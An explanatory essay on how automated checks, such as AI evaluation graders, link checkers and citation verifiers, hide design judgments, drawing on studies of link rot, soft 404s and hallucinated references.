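# Automatic checks that look deterministic but depend on judgment

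## What makes a check deterministic, and where does judgment enter it?

People who use AI systems at scale cannot read everything the systems write, so they use programs to do much of the checking. These programs may open every link in a report, look up each cited paper in a catalogue, or compare a model's answer with an answer key. A check is any procedure that takes an output and returns a verdict, usually pass or fail, though sometimes it returns none. A verifier, which engineers also call a "grader" or "checker", is a program or model that runs a check automatically. A check's specification is the written statement of what it accepts, rejects and leaves undecided.

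Developers use these verdicts to rank models by the share of outputs that pass, and they train new models to pass more often. Somebody had to decide what each check compares, what it ignores and how close is close enough, and another person might have decided differently. Because the check runs as ordinary code, its verdicts look objective. A hidden judgment is an interpretive choice that affects verdicts but isn't mentioned where the results appear.

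### Four properties

A check is deterministic if it returns the same verdict every time on the same input. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a program that issues a ticket whenever the sensor shows a car above the speed limit. A check is objective if its verdict does not depend on who designed or applied it. It is reliable if it gives consistent verdicts across repeats and raters, and valid if it measures the property that its user cares about.

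A program that passes an essay as "well sourced" whenever it contains at least ten footnote marks is deterministic, because it always returns the same verdict on the same essay. But it has almost no validity, since it would pass an essay with ten footnotes to unreliable sources and fail one with nine footnotes to excellent sources. Whether it is objective is less clear. Anyone who runs it gets the same result, but someone chose the number ten, and a colleague who preferred eight would have passed some essays that this program fails. Determinism removes the influence of the person who applies the check, but not that of the person who designed it.

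It is just as common for a check to measure the right thing without being deterministic. A panel of librarians will sometimes disagree about whether an essay is well sourced, so the panel is not deterministic and is only fairly reliable, but it will still track the quality of the sources far better than the footnote counter does.

### Seven steps inside a check

Suppose a model is asked when two companies signed a contract. It replies that they signed on 12 March and that the contract took effect on 1 April. The answer key lists "12/03". To check whether the reply matches, a verifier has to go through seven steps, and its designer makes a choice at each.

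1. Choose the object. The check could apply to the whole reply, to its last line, or only to the statement about signing. If the whole reply counts, a wrong date for the contract taking effect could sink a correct signing date.
2. Extract it. A program that takes the first date it finds gets 12 March. One that takes the last date, on the theory that models put their answer at the end, gets 1 April and fails a correct reply.
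3. Normalise it, which means putting it in a standard form. "12 March", "March 12th" and "12 MAR" can all become day 12, month 3. The reply gives no year, so the designer must either leave the year blank or fill in a likely one.
4. Choose what to compare it with. Here that is the key, and the key needs reading too. In Britain "12/03" is 12 March; in the United States it is 3 December. The designer could also go back to the contract itself, or allow a list of acceptable answers.
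5. Compare. As strings of characters, "12 March" and "12/03" differ. As pairs of day and month they are the same on the British reading. As points in the calendar they are either 0 or 266 days apart.
6. Apply a threshold. Zero days is the natural tolerance for a contract. For an event that people in several time zones recorded, one day might be fairer.
7. Turn the result into a verdict. If nothing in the key settles whether the day or the month comes first, the verifier can fail the reply, pass it on the friendlier reading, or return no verdict. Somebody then has to decide whether "no verdict" lowers the model's score or drops out of the count.

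A verifier that compares characters fails this reply. One that uses the British reading of the key passes it, one that uses the American reading fails it, and one whose designer anticipated both readings returns no verdict. All four verifiers are deterministic. Even an exact string match takes the plainest option at each step, by applying no normalisation, accepting only one answer and allowing no tolerance.

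### The speed-limit experiment

A speed limit should be one of the easiest rules to turn into a check, because it compares one number with another. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti had 52 programmers try this. They presented the results in 2013 in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which later became a chapter of the book *Robot Law*.

The researchers took speed readings from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and compiled the matching speed limits by hand. According to the Practical Ethics blog post *Strict-ish liability?*, the drive lasted about an hour and the programmers worked independently. Each wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. Given the same readings and limits, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that a typical driver could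 collect more than 500 tickets in a one-hour trip, on a route with at most two police cars on any given day.

Ars Technica (2013), in *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"*, quotes the paper on how the researchers gave three groups of programmers different instructions. The programmers were third-year computer science students with two weeks for the job. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". A second apparently had to implement its intent. The quotation is missing some words here, but Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) gives the choice between letter and intent as its example of what made the programs differ. The third group worked from a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed, and also heard a spoken briefing on it.

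A small example shows how the counts could spread so far. If the limit is 65 miles per hour and five readings in a row are 66, 67, 64, 66 and 66, a program that treats each reading above the limit as an offence issues four tickets. One that treats an unbroken run of speeding as a single offence issues two. One that allows five miles per hour of grace, as many police officers do, issues none. In terms of the seven steps, these programs differ over the object (a reading or a stretch of driving) and the threshold. The threshold mattered more on this road because hills pushed the car above the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it, so a strict program would ticket a driver who was trying to comply.

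Since the data and the law stayed fixed, the spread must come from the programmers and their instructions. How much comes from each is harder to tell, because the range, from no tickets to one per reading, pools all three groups. The researchers concluded that results can vary widely unless the responsible authority takes precautions such as drafting a specification and testing the software rigorously. The experiment had no correct number of tickets to compare with, so we can't tell which programs, if any, applied the law properly. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads under their programs' control, all but one refused, and the one who agreed wanted a secret exemption for herself.

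The largest limit on the result is that the programmers had no legal training. A traffic lawyer would know how courts count a long stretch of speeding, and 52 traffic lawyers might have produced a much narrower range. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, partly tested this by giving part of the US Bankruptcy Code to fifteen teams, nine of only computer scientists and six that paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even with a legal expert on the team, the tools mostly gave incorrect legal advice and applied harsher standards than the law does, and the participants did not notice the errors. Law students are not bankruptcy lawyers, and the researchers deliberately picked a statute with some vague parts, so this is weaker evidence about a rule as precise as a speed limit. But it is evidence against the idea that one person who knows the law is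 enough to get the translation into code right.

Major League Baseball had expertise, plenty of time, and a rule that looks just as precise. A pitch is a strike if it passes over home plate between a point just below the batter's kneecap and a line midway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) follows the league's effort to make that call with cameras and software. The effort took seven years, and the zone the system enforced in 2025 still differed from the rulebook's, though fans praised its calls as "correct". It was difficult partly because the league had no single zone to copy. The rulebook defines one but also makes the umpire's judgment final, and the zone used in games had always been a mixture of the two.

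Wang and colleagues argue that such technology is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. That seems right for a league, which sets its own rule and can change it. It fits less well when a program checks whether a cited paper exists, because the program's output doesn't affect whether the paper exists.

### How engineers sort their graders

People who build tests for AI systems know that code can reject a good answer. Anthropic's 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into three types and lists the strengths and weaknesses of each.

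| Type of grader | Typical methods | Strengths | Weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code-based | String matching, software tests, inspection of the final state | Fast, cheap, objective, reproducible, easy to debug | Brittle to valid variations, lacking in nuance |
| Model-based | Scoring against a rubric, comparing answers in pairs | Flexible, scalable, handles open-ended work | Non-deterministic, dearer than code, needs calibration against people |
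| Human | Expert review, crowdsourcing, spot checks | Gold-standard quality, matches the judgment of expert users | Expensive, slow, experts hard to find in numbers |

"Objective" and "brittle to valid variations" appear in the same row. The two are compatible if "objective" means only that the verdict does not depend on who is grading. In a stricter sense, the verdict must not depend on the check's designer either. A string match is not objective in that sense, because it rejects valid variations that the designer did not foresee.

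One of Anthropic's own examples shows that a check labeled deterministic can depend on judgment. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research results. A researcher then found, among other problems, that the grader was marking "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". The two numbers differ by about 0.005, so a tolerance of 0.01 would have passed the answer and a tolerance of 0.001 would have failed it. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other bugs and gave the model a less restrictive software setup. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much of the rise came from the rounding rule alone.

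The evaluation organisation METR made a similar but smaller mistake. Some of its tasks instructed the model to reach a stated score, but the grading required it to exceed that score, a difference of one character in code (`>=` versus `>`). A model that followed the instructions exactly therefore failed, and models that ignored the stated goal got better marks.

A third case from the guide concerns validity more than tolerance. In a flight-booking test, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did, but it failed the test as written. The grader seems to have worked exactly as its designer intended, yet it rejected a result that a customer would want.

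Code-based checks are still useful, and Anthropic recommends deterministic graders wherever possible, with models for work that code cannot handle and some human grading as a further check. It also asks that two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict on any task, which depends more on the specification than on the software. As a rule, its engineers do not take a score at face value until someone has examined how the test works and read some transcripts.

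### Error rates, coverage and agreement

To measure how often a verifier is wrong, a tester needs reference labels, the verdicts that count as correct in the test. These usually come from people. For example, a careful reader might label 100 replies about contract dates, marking 70 right and 30 wrong, and a date verifier might then check the same replies.

| | Reader: right | Reader: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
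| Verifier passes | 56 | 2 |
| Verifier fails | 8 | 24 |
| Verifier returns no verdict | 6 | 4 |

Coverage is the share of items on which the verifier returns any verdict, here 90 out of 100. A false positive is a wrong reply that the verifier accepts. Among those 90 items, it accepts 2 of the 26 wrong replies, a false positive rate of about 8%. A false negative is a right reply that the verifier rejects. It rejects 8 of the 64 right replies, a false negative rate of 12.5%. The terms swap for a tool that flags errors, so a false positive is then a correct date that the tool flags as wrong.

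Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two sets of verdicts match. The verifier agrees with the reader on 56 + 24 = 80 of the 90 items, about 89%. If the tester leaves the verifier unchanged but counts the ten "no verdict" replies as fails at the seventh step, coverage becomes 100%, the false negative rate rises to 14 out of 70, or 20%, and agreement falls to 84%.

Agreement can also look good for a dull reason. If nearly everything passes, two raters will mostly agree even when neither is paying attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the description that Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, gives, it adjusts the agreement rate for the agreement two coders would reach anyway. The formula is

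κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement follows from how often each rater gives each verdict. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose two raters each pass 50 of 100 items and agree on 84. By chance they would both pass 25% of the items and both fail another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68. If each rater instead passes 90 of the 100 and they again agree on 84, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa drops to 0.02 / 0.18, about 0.11. Raw agreement is 84% in both cases, but in the second the raters rarely agree on which items should fail, which is probably what the user wanted to know. When failures are very rare, though, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply, so it is best to print the underlying counts as well.

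Perez also reports agreement figures from a study in which two coders classified the same incidents on several questions. They chose the same value for 91% of incidents on a preliminary screen, 80% on the mechanism that caused a stop, and 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Agreement may well have been lower on some questions because they call for more judgment, but the raw percentages alone cannot establish this, because two coders will agree by chance more often on a question with two possible answers than on one with five.

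### Defect, ambiguity or disagreement

An agreement figure does not show why two verdicts differ, and the remedy depends on the reason. One possible reason is a coding defect, where the program departs from its specification. In the date example, a programmer might have meant to read the day first but swapped the two fields by mistake. Another is an ambiguous specification. If the text never mentions the order of day and month, two programs can both follow it and still give different verdicts. People can also read the text in the same way but disagree about the concept behind it. Two of them may accept that the reply says "12 March" with no year, but disagree about whether that answers the question of when the companies signed.

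Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine AI models turn ten provisions of EU law into decision trees, and found both defects and ambiguities. Each tree joins conditions with "and", "or" and their negations, and ends in a yes or no, such as whether a practice is lawful. A language model matched up the conditions in different trees, and a logic solver then listed every combination of facts on which two trees gave different answers. About half of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common to compare disagreed on some cases. These included pairs that shared most of their structure, and structure was a poor guide to how many cases two trees would disagree on.

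One dispute came from a plain defect. The EU directive on unfair contract terms covers terms that the parties did not individually negotiate. The model Kimi K2.5 counted a term as not individually negotiated only if the supplier had drafted it in advance and could not prove that it was negotiated. Two other models accepted either condition, which Vernie and Grabmair judge to be correct, so the defect can be fixed by changing an "and" to an "or".

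Another disagreement came from the text itself. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some systems that sort people by race from biometric data, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models interpreted the exception as covering any use by the police, while four others applied it only if the police had acquired the data lawfully. The European Commission, in its guidelines, and civil-society groups also disagree about the clause's syntax. Redrafting the clause could settle the question, but debugging could not. Vernie and Grabmair gave the models only the text of each provision, without the guidelines and case law a lawyer would consult, so more context might remove some of the disagreement.

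Speeding is an example of the third kind. A speed limit of 65 is clear, and a program that tickets a driver at 66 has no bug, but people still disagree about whether speeding tickets are meant for someone going 66. A case is a contested item when competent judges follow the stated rule and reach different verdicts. A designer can pick a side and say so, or have the verifier return no verdict, but more careful code won't remove the disagreement.

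In practice the boundaries are unclear. The dispute over the AI Act's exception is ostensibly about grammar, but it is probably also about what people think the police should be free to do. Comparing programs with one another has a further limitation, because it reveals only where they differ. In the contract case, it could not reveal a second mistake, which Kimi K2.5 shared with GLM-5.1, one of the two models that got the "or" right. Both treated advance drafting as part of the definition of a term that nobody negotiated, but the directive gives it only as a default case and allows a term to qualify in other ways.

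## Does the link work?

A link check looks simple because the program only has to find out whether a page opens. The program first looks up the address's server in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. If there is no entry, the test ends. Otherwise the program connects to the server and requests either the whole page or, to save time, only its header information. The server replies with a three-digit status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 300s redirect the program to another address, those in the 400s indicate a problem with the request, and those in the 500s indicate a problem with the server.

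The designer has to decide how long to wait for a reply, how many redirects to follow and whether to retry after a failure. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, waited up to 20 seconds and tried once. *Losing My Revolution* (2012), a study of links shared on social media, repeated its requests several times over a week. A link whose server was down for an afternoon could count as broken under the first procedure and as working under the second.

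### What a status code can hide

A server can send status 200 ("OK") along with an error message. Engineers call this a soft 404, after the 404 ("Not Found") that the server should have sent. A server can also redirect a request for a missing article to the site's home page, or send a login form instead of the article. If the domain has changed hands, the new owner may show only a placeholder. The program records 200 in all these cases.

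*Characterizing "Permanently Dead" Links on Wikipedia* (Nyayachavadi, Zhu and Madhyastha, 2022) tested 10,000 links that InternetArchiveBot, a Wikipedia program, had marked as permanently dead. About 16% returned 200. One of these, an address for basketball results on a Baku 2017 site, led to a page of soccer events on another site. To separate such cases from real recoveries, the researchers also requested each address with its last part replaced by 25 random characters. If a site gave practically the same response to the nonsense address, the original page was presumably missing too. Only 305 of the 1,650 links that returned 200 passed this test, or 3% of the whole sample. Most of those probably started working again when the site added a redirect to the page's new address.

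Deciding whether two pages are "practically the same" requires a similarity threshold. Nyayachavadi and colleagues set it at 99%. *Quantifying Orphaned Annotations in Hypothes.is* (2015), which looks for hidden login pages as well as missing pages, uses 93%. The best simple detector in Zhang's tests uses 30%, alongside other signals. The three studies measure similarity in different ways, so the thresholds are not directly comparable.

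In October 2026 Zhang fetched 7,293 pages with a basic program that does not run the scripts many pages rely on. Of the pages that returned status 200, 20.9% lacked their main content. Many were empty frames that a script should have filled, and others were error pages, block notices or tests to check that the visitor is human. A language model assigned these labels. When a second model reviewed a sample, the estimate for that part of the data fell from 25.5% to 20.0%. A person who judged some of the same pages initially agreed with the second model on 47 of 57. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but it seems clear that the problem is roughly this size. Zhang also requested a random address from each site, and 13.1% of the sites that replied returned 200 for a page that had never existed.

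A code can also make a live page look dead. Code 403 means "Forbidden" and 429 means "Too Many Requests", and sites often send them to programs while showing the page to people. In Zhang's data, 21.5% of pages returned one of these codes or 401, which means a login is required. When Zhang requested those pages again with an automated browser, 43.5% returned 200, although some of those responses may have been block notices.

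### Four meanings of "valid"

Someone who asks whether a link is valid may want to know any of four things:

- Does the server answer?
- Is the intended page there?
- Does the page still say what it said when the author cited it?
- Can this reader open it?

A link can work in one sense and fail in another. A newspaper article behind a paywall may be unchanged, but a reader without a subscription can't open it. A shop's price list may open for everyone but no longer show the price that an author cited last year. A status code is good evidence only about whether the server responds. Even a link that passes all of these tests may lead to a page that never supported the claim citing it.

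Researchers do not always distinguish missing pages from changed ones. *SemLink* (2026), which proposes a tool for testing links, uses "semantic drift" for placeholder pages, soft 404s and pages whose content has changed a great deal. An author could fix a soft 404 by finding the page's new address, but only an older copy would help if the page had been rewritten.

### Link rot and content drift

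Link rot is the gradual failure of links as pages move or disappear, and content drift is when a page changes but stays at the same address. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) summarizes older research on both problems in scholarly references. A 2014 study found that a fifth of links had rotted, and a 2016 study found that over 75% of references led to content that had changed since it was cited.

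A well-known figure on links in legal writing comes from a 2014 study by Jonathan Zittrain, Kendra Albert and Lawrence Lessig. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) cite it twice in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. In the main text, they write that over 70% of the addresses in the Harvard Law Review "no longer resolve", but in an appendix they write that over 70% no longer link to the content originally cited. The appendix version also covers pages that open normally but have changed, so a status check alone could not establish it.

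Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38% of webpages from 2013 were gone by October 2023, as were 25% of all pages sampled from 2013 to 2023. Pew counted a page as gone only if DNS had no entry for its domain or the server sent one of nine codes, such as 404 or 503 ("Service Unavailable"). It counted soft 404s, 403s and most timeouts as accessible. *Losing My Revolution* counted 403s and missing replies as failures and also tested for soft 404s.

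The choice of pages affects the result at least as much as the rule does. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), by the web-archiving research group WS-DL, cites an estimate by the company Ahrefs that 66% of links from 2013 were dead. That is nearly double the Pew figure, and the group attributes the gap largely to differences in the samples.

Zhang's newer data include 4,795 addresses from ExpertQA, a set of expert-written questions with AI answers whose sources were checked in 2023. In October 2026, 11.8% of these addresses were dead according to their status codes. The share rises to 16.0% if we also count addresses that returned 200 but served an error page, a different page or a placeholder.

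The effect on content drift was larger. Zhang took pages that had supported a claim in 2023 and asked a language model whether they still did. When every response with status 200 counted as the page, 21.9% appeared to have drifted. When Zhang excluded unusable responses, the figure fell to 5.8%. In most of the apparent cases, the program had received an error page, a block notice or an empty frame, which is not evidence that anyone rewrote the original. The model's mistakes may account for part of the gap.

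### Broken and "hallucinated" links in AI answers

Rao and colleagues studied how often AI systems cite web addresses that don't work. They write that whether an address exists is "binary and externally verifiable", which makes it easier to check automatically than a claim in prose.

Rao and colleagues used two collections. The first, DRBench, has 100 research questions with answers that other researchers had already gathered. They report that it contains 53,090 web addresses and give results for ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The counts for those ten add up to only 23,269, so the total probably includes systems they left out. For the second, they put 2,177 ExpertQA questions from 32 fields to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which produced 168,021 addresses. Newer models have since replaced all of these systems.

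On DRBench, between 5% and 18% of each system's addresses were non-resolving, meaning the request failed, and between 3% and 13% were "hallucinated", meaning the address had probably never existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and writes long reports, had the highest rates on both measures. Together, the two deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But that difference comes from Gemini's agent, since OpenAI's hallucinated only 3.5%.

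On ExpertQA, 8.2% of addresses did not resolve, with rates ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's rate varied the most, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. Rao and colleagues give no hallucination rate for ExpertQA, so the 3–13% range comes from DRBench alone.

The program counts an address as non-resolving if it returns any status code in the 400s or 500s except 403, or if the connection fails or times out. It then looks up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved webpages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the address is labeled "stale". Otherwise it is labeled "hallucinated". Reddit addresses count as live because Reddit rejects rapid automated requests, but the ones the researchers tried individually did open.

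The Reddit rule matters for GPT-5.1 because 18.2% of its ExpertQA citations went to Reddit. Its non-resolving rate is 8.5% if those links are counted as live, 10.4% if they are left out, and 26.7% if they are counted as dead. The highest figure is an extreme case, since the links worked when tried one at a time. But leaving them out would be an ordinary choice, and it would give GPT-5.1 the worst rate of the three models, above Claude's 9.4%.

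Excluding 403 responses has a similar effect on Claude. They were returned for 17.0% of Claude's addresses and 6.6% of Gemini's, and many came from academic publishers. If they counted as dead, as they did in *Losing My Revolution*, Claude's dead-link rate would rise to about 26% and Gemini's from 4.2% to about 11%.

Rao and colleagues also audited the addresses that their link-checking tool, urlhealth, could not classify. These had returned a code other than 200 or 404, or had not replied. The researchers opened 600 of them in an automated browser. The real page loaded for 32%, a paywall, robot test or rate limit blocked the browser for 57%, and the other 11% were dead. The paper counts the first two groups as "not dead", a label that covers 99.7% of the addresses that had returned 403. For 84% of those, though, the browser was blocked, so the audit doesn't show whether the cited page exists.

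### Are the figures lower bounds?

Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates "conservative lower bounds", partly because the Wayback Machine is incomplete. But gaps in the archive raise the estimate, because a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it has no snapshot and so counts as hallucinated. They acknowledge this in a footnote.

Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) can be used to estimate the size of the problem. It looks up Pew's sample of pages, all of which once existed, in the Wayback Machine. Across the whole sample, 26% of pages were dead and 16% were dead but archived, so 38% of the dead pages had no snapshot. Among general webpages, 27% were dead and 13% were dead but archived, so 52% of the dead pages had no snapshot. Rao and colleagues' rule would label all of these unarchived dead pages hallucinated.

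If dead pages cited by AI systems lack snapshots at the same rates, the number of stale addresses can be used to estimate how many real pages have died. For example, if 5.2% of a system's addresses are stale and 62% of dead pages have snapshots, then about 8.4% of its addresses (5.2 / 0.62) belong to real pages that have died. The rest of the addresses that don't resolve would be fabricated.

| System | Non-resolving | "Stale" | "Hallucinated" | Fabricated, if 38% of dead pages lack a snapshot | Fabricated, if 52% do |
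| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% | about 10% | about 8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% | about 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% |

On this assumption, gaps in the archive could explain all the "hallucinated" addresses from OpenAI's agent and Claude, but not those from Gemini's agent. GPT-4.1 and three other OpenAI models had no stale addresses, which is hard to explain by gaps alone because the archive should have had snapshots of at least some dead pages. The most likely explanation is that these models fabricated the addresses, though something in the addresses, such as an extra parameter at the end, may have made the archive lookup fail.

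The assumption may well underestimate the archive's coverage. AI systems probably cite more prominent pages than a random crawl collects, and archives tend to cover prominent pages better. In a sample of links from New York Times articles, the Internet Archive found snapshots for about 95% of the dead ones. But it drew that sample from pages it had already saved, so the figure is probably too high.

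Lookups can also fail when a snapshot exists. InternetArchiveBot treated a slow reply from the archive as proof that no copy existed, and Nyayachavadi and colleagues found that 11% of the links it had marked "permanently dead" had a usable-looking snapshot. Rao and colleagues query the same service. New snapshots are also becoming scarcer. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that 23 major news sites block the crawler commonly used for the Wayback Machine and that the Guardian keeps its articles out of the Internet Archive's query service. Engadget reports that Reddit has closed its posts and comments to the archive.

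The argument for a lower bound is stronger in other cases. An invented address on a site with soft 404s returns 200 and counts as live. An invented article on a publisher's site may return the same 403 as a real one, and the rules count an invented Reddit thread as live. Nobody has measured how many fabrications these cases hide.

About half of the dead addresses among urlhealth's undecided cases were connection failures, which the main rule already counts as non-resolving. The browser audit therefore adds less than Rao and colleagues suggest when they argue that these dead addresses are missing from their reported rates. The main rule probably also counts some working sites as broken, since 52% of the connection failures in the audit were not dead when checked in a browser. With sizeable errors in both directions, the 3–13% range is better read as a rough estimate than as a minimum.

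### Ten addresses under three rules

A small invented example shows the effect of the rules. Under Pew Research Center's narrow rule, a link is broken only if DNS has no entry or the server sends one of the nine codes. Rao and colleagues use the broad rule for their main results. Under the content rule, a link works if the program receives the cited page and is broken if the server reports the page missing or sends an unrelated one. In any other case, the content rule gives no verdict.

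| Response to the request | Narrow rule | Broad rule | Content rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200, the cited article | Works | Works | Works |
| 200, the cited article with a figure changed since the citation | Works | Works | Works |
| 200, after a redirect to the home page | Works | Works | Broken |
| 200, a login form | Works | Works | No verdict |
| 404 from a museum | Broken | Broken | Broken |
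| 404 from a university | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| 403 from a publisher | Works | Works | No verdict |
| 429 from a news site | Works | Broken | No verdict |
| 503 from a government site | Broken | Broken | No verdict |
| DNS entry found, but no reply in time | Works | Broken | No verdict |

The share of links counted as broken is 30% under the narrow rule, 50% under the broad rule and 30% under the content rule. The narrow and content rules differ on which links count as broken, since one fails the government site and the other fails the redirect to the home page. All three rules give the same result for only four of the ten addresses. One of those is the article with the changed figure, which passes under every rule because none of them compares a page with its earlier version.

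Suppose the Wayback Machine has snapshots of the museum and government pages but of none of the other failures. Three of the ten addresses then count as "hallucinated" under Rao and colleagues' definition: the university page, the news article and the page on the slow server. A reader might be able to open the last two without trouble.

### What a link checker can still catch

Rao and colleagues argue that link checking is worth doing despite such problems, and they have good evidence. Their tool urlhealth, 83 lines of code, labels an address live if it returns 200. If it returns 404, the tool labels it dead if the Wayback Machine has a snapshot and likely hallucinated if not. It labels all other responses unknown. They gave the tool to three models answering 435 ExpertQA questions and let them replace bad links before finishing. The share of non-resolving links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for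 GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Claude has the lowest starting rate of the three models here, although it had the highest non-resolving rate under the broad rule in the main results. The smaller set of questions may explain part of the change. The different rule may also contribute, because urlhealth classifies a timeout or a 429 as "unknown", while the broad rule counts it as a failure.

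The final rates also come from urlhealth, the same tool the models used to correct themselves, so they show that the models removed nearly all the failures it can detect. A model that replaced a dead link with a soft 404 would have improved its score as much as one that found a working source. Between 10% and 20% of the addresses the models proposed remained unknown. The tool also helps only if the model acts on its results. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were still not live.

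Some soft 404s are easy to catch. Zhang tested a detector that flags a response if it has fewer than 930 characters of text, resembles the site's response to a random address, or comes from a redirect to the home page. It caught 86% of the unusable responses in a reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. Most of the unusable responses it missed were page frames with no article but enough menu text to pass for one.

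## Does the cited work exist, and is it the same work?

A scholarly reference usually gives a work's authors, title, year and journal, so a reader can look for the work even after its link has died. Programs that check references use these details to search a catalogue for a record that resembles the reference, and report a problem if they find none. Interest in these programs has grown because language models sometimes produce references to works that never existed, often with believable titles and the names of real researchers. But a real paper can look invented if it is missing from the catalogue, as can a real web page that is missing from the Wayback Machine.

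### From a file to a verdict

The program first has to extract the references from the file. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) did this for 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language technology. It found that GROBID, a common extraction program, often missed references when the list ran on to a new page, and extracted only about 10 references from some papers that had 50. The study worked around this by using another program to locate the reference list first. The program never checks the references it misses at this stage, so coverage can fall without anyone noticing.

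Publishers' own data can be wrong too. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) used data from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the proceedings of many computing-education conferences, to examine references in that field's papers. They looked closely at 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the cited paper. In 229 of these, the largest group, the PDF was correct and the ACM's data file was wrong. In one file, the name "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar".

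Next, the program splits each reference into fields such as authors, title and year. Denny and colleagues used a small language model in a deterministic mode for this, but such a model can still put a subtitle or a conference name in the wrong field.

The program then queries one or more databases. Sakai and colleagues checked only references that mentioned an ACL venue or arXiv, a large archive of preprints, because both have well-kept catalogues. They point out that many other fields have nothing comparable.

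To compare titles, Sakai and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Their score is

similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer title.

If no title in the databases scores 0.9 or more, a person checks the reference by hand.

In one of their examples, the search engine Semantic Scholar lists a paper as "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", leaving out the last three words, "language generation tasks". The full title has 86 characters and the short one has 60, so the distance is 26 and the similarity is about 0.70. An author who copies the short title gets a flag even though the paper exists.

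The check can just as easily make the opposite mistake and accept an invented study. Suppose a model cites "Effects of sleep loss on memory in younger adults", which doesn't exist, and the real paper is "Effects of sleep loss on memory in older adults". Four edits turn one title into the other, and the longer title has 49 characters, so the similarity is about 0.92 and the citation passes. A higher threshold would catch the invented title but would also reject more real papers whose titles contain small errors.

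Finally, somebody has to decide why a reference has no match. The author or a language model may have invented it, the program may have misread the title, or the work may be real but missing from the databases.

### The same work or a different one?

Many papers appear first as a preprint and later in a journal, sometimes with a new title or an extra author. A reference that combines the preprint's title with the journal's year matches neither record exactly, but most readers would accept it. Nature (2026) describes a harder case. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac came across a citation whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. It listed the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI, a paper's permanent identifier, did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac suspected that AI had made up the citation. A program that accepts loose title matches might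 have treated it as a slightly garbled reference to a real work.

Two editions of a textbook can share a title and authors but differ in content, so a program that ignores the year treats them as one work. Kafka's *Der Process* and its English translation, *The Trial*, are the same novel to most readers, but comparing the titles letter by letter finds almost nothing in common. The exact edition matters when a scholar quotes a particular page, but not when they only mention the plot.

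Authors are hard to check even when the title is right. Denny and colleagues found a reference with the correct title, conference and DOI of a 2023 paper on AI code generation, but it listed as authors three prominent researchers who had not written it. A title search accepts this reference, and a comparison of authors catches it. But the same comparison also flags a reference that lists only four of a paper's six authors, which is an ordinary human slip. Committee reports are even harder to check. One paper credited *Computing Curricula 2020* to "CC Taskforce" and another to four people. Denny and colleagues accepted 150 references to such reports as valid.

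Some works are in no database, such as local-government reports, many theses and articles in small journals that do not publish in English. A failed search for one of these is very weak evidence that the work is invented.

### What counts as a hallucinated reference

Denny and colleagues started with 113,588 references from computing-education papers published since 2021 and narrowed them to 464 candidates. Of these, 225 had the title of a real ACM paper but an error in the listed authors. The other 239 appeared to cite a computing-education venue, but Semantic Scholar had no paper with that title.

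An earlier classification scheme by Li and colleagues would count all 225 author errors as hallucinations. Denny and colleagues used a stricter definition, which required verifiably fabricated information, such as invented authors or a page number on which no paper begins. Leaving out an author was not enough. Only 30 references, in 14 papers, met this definition.

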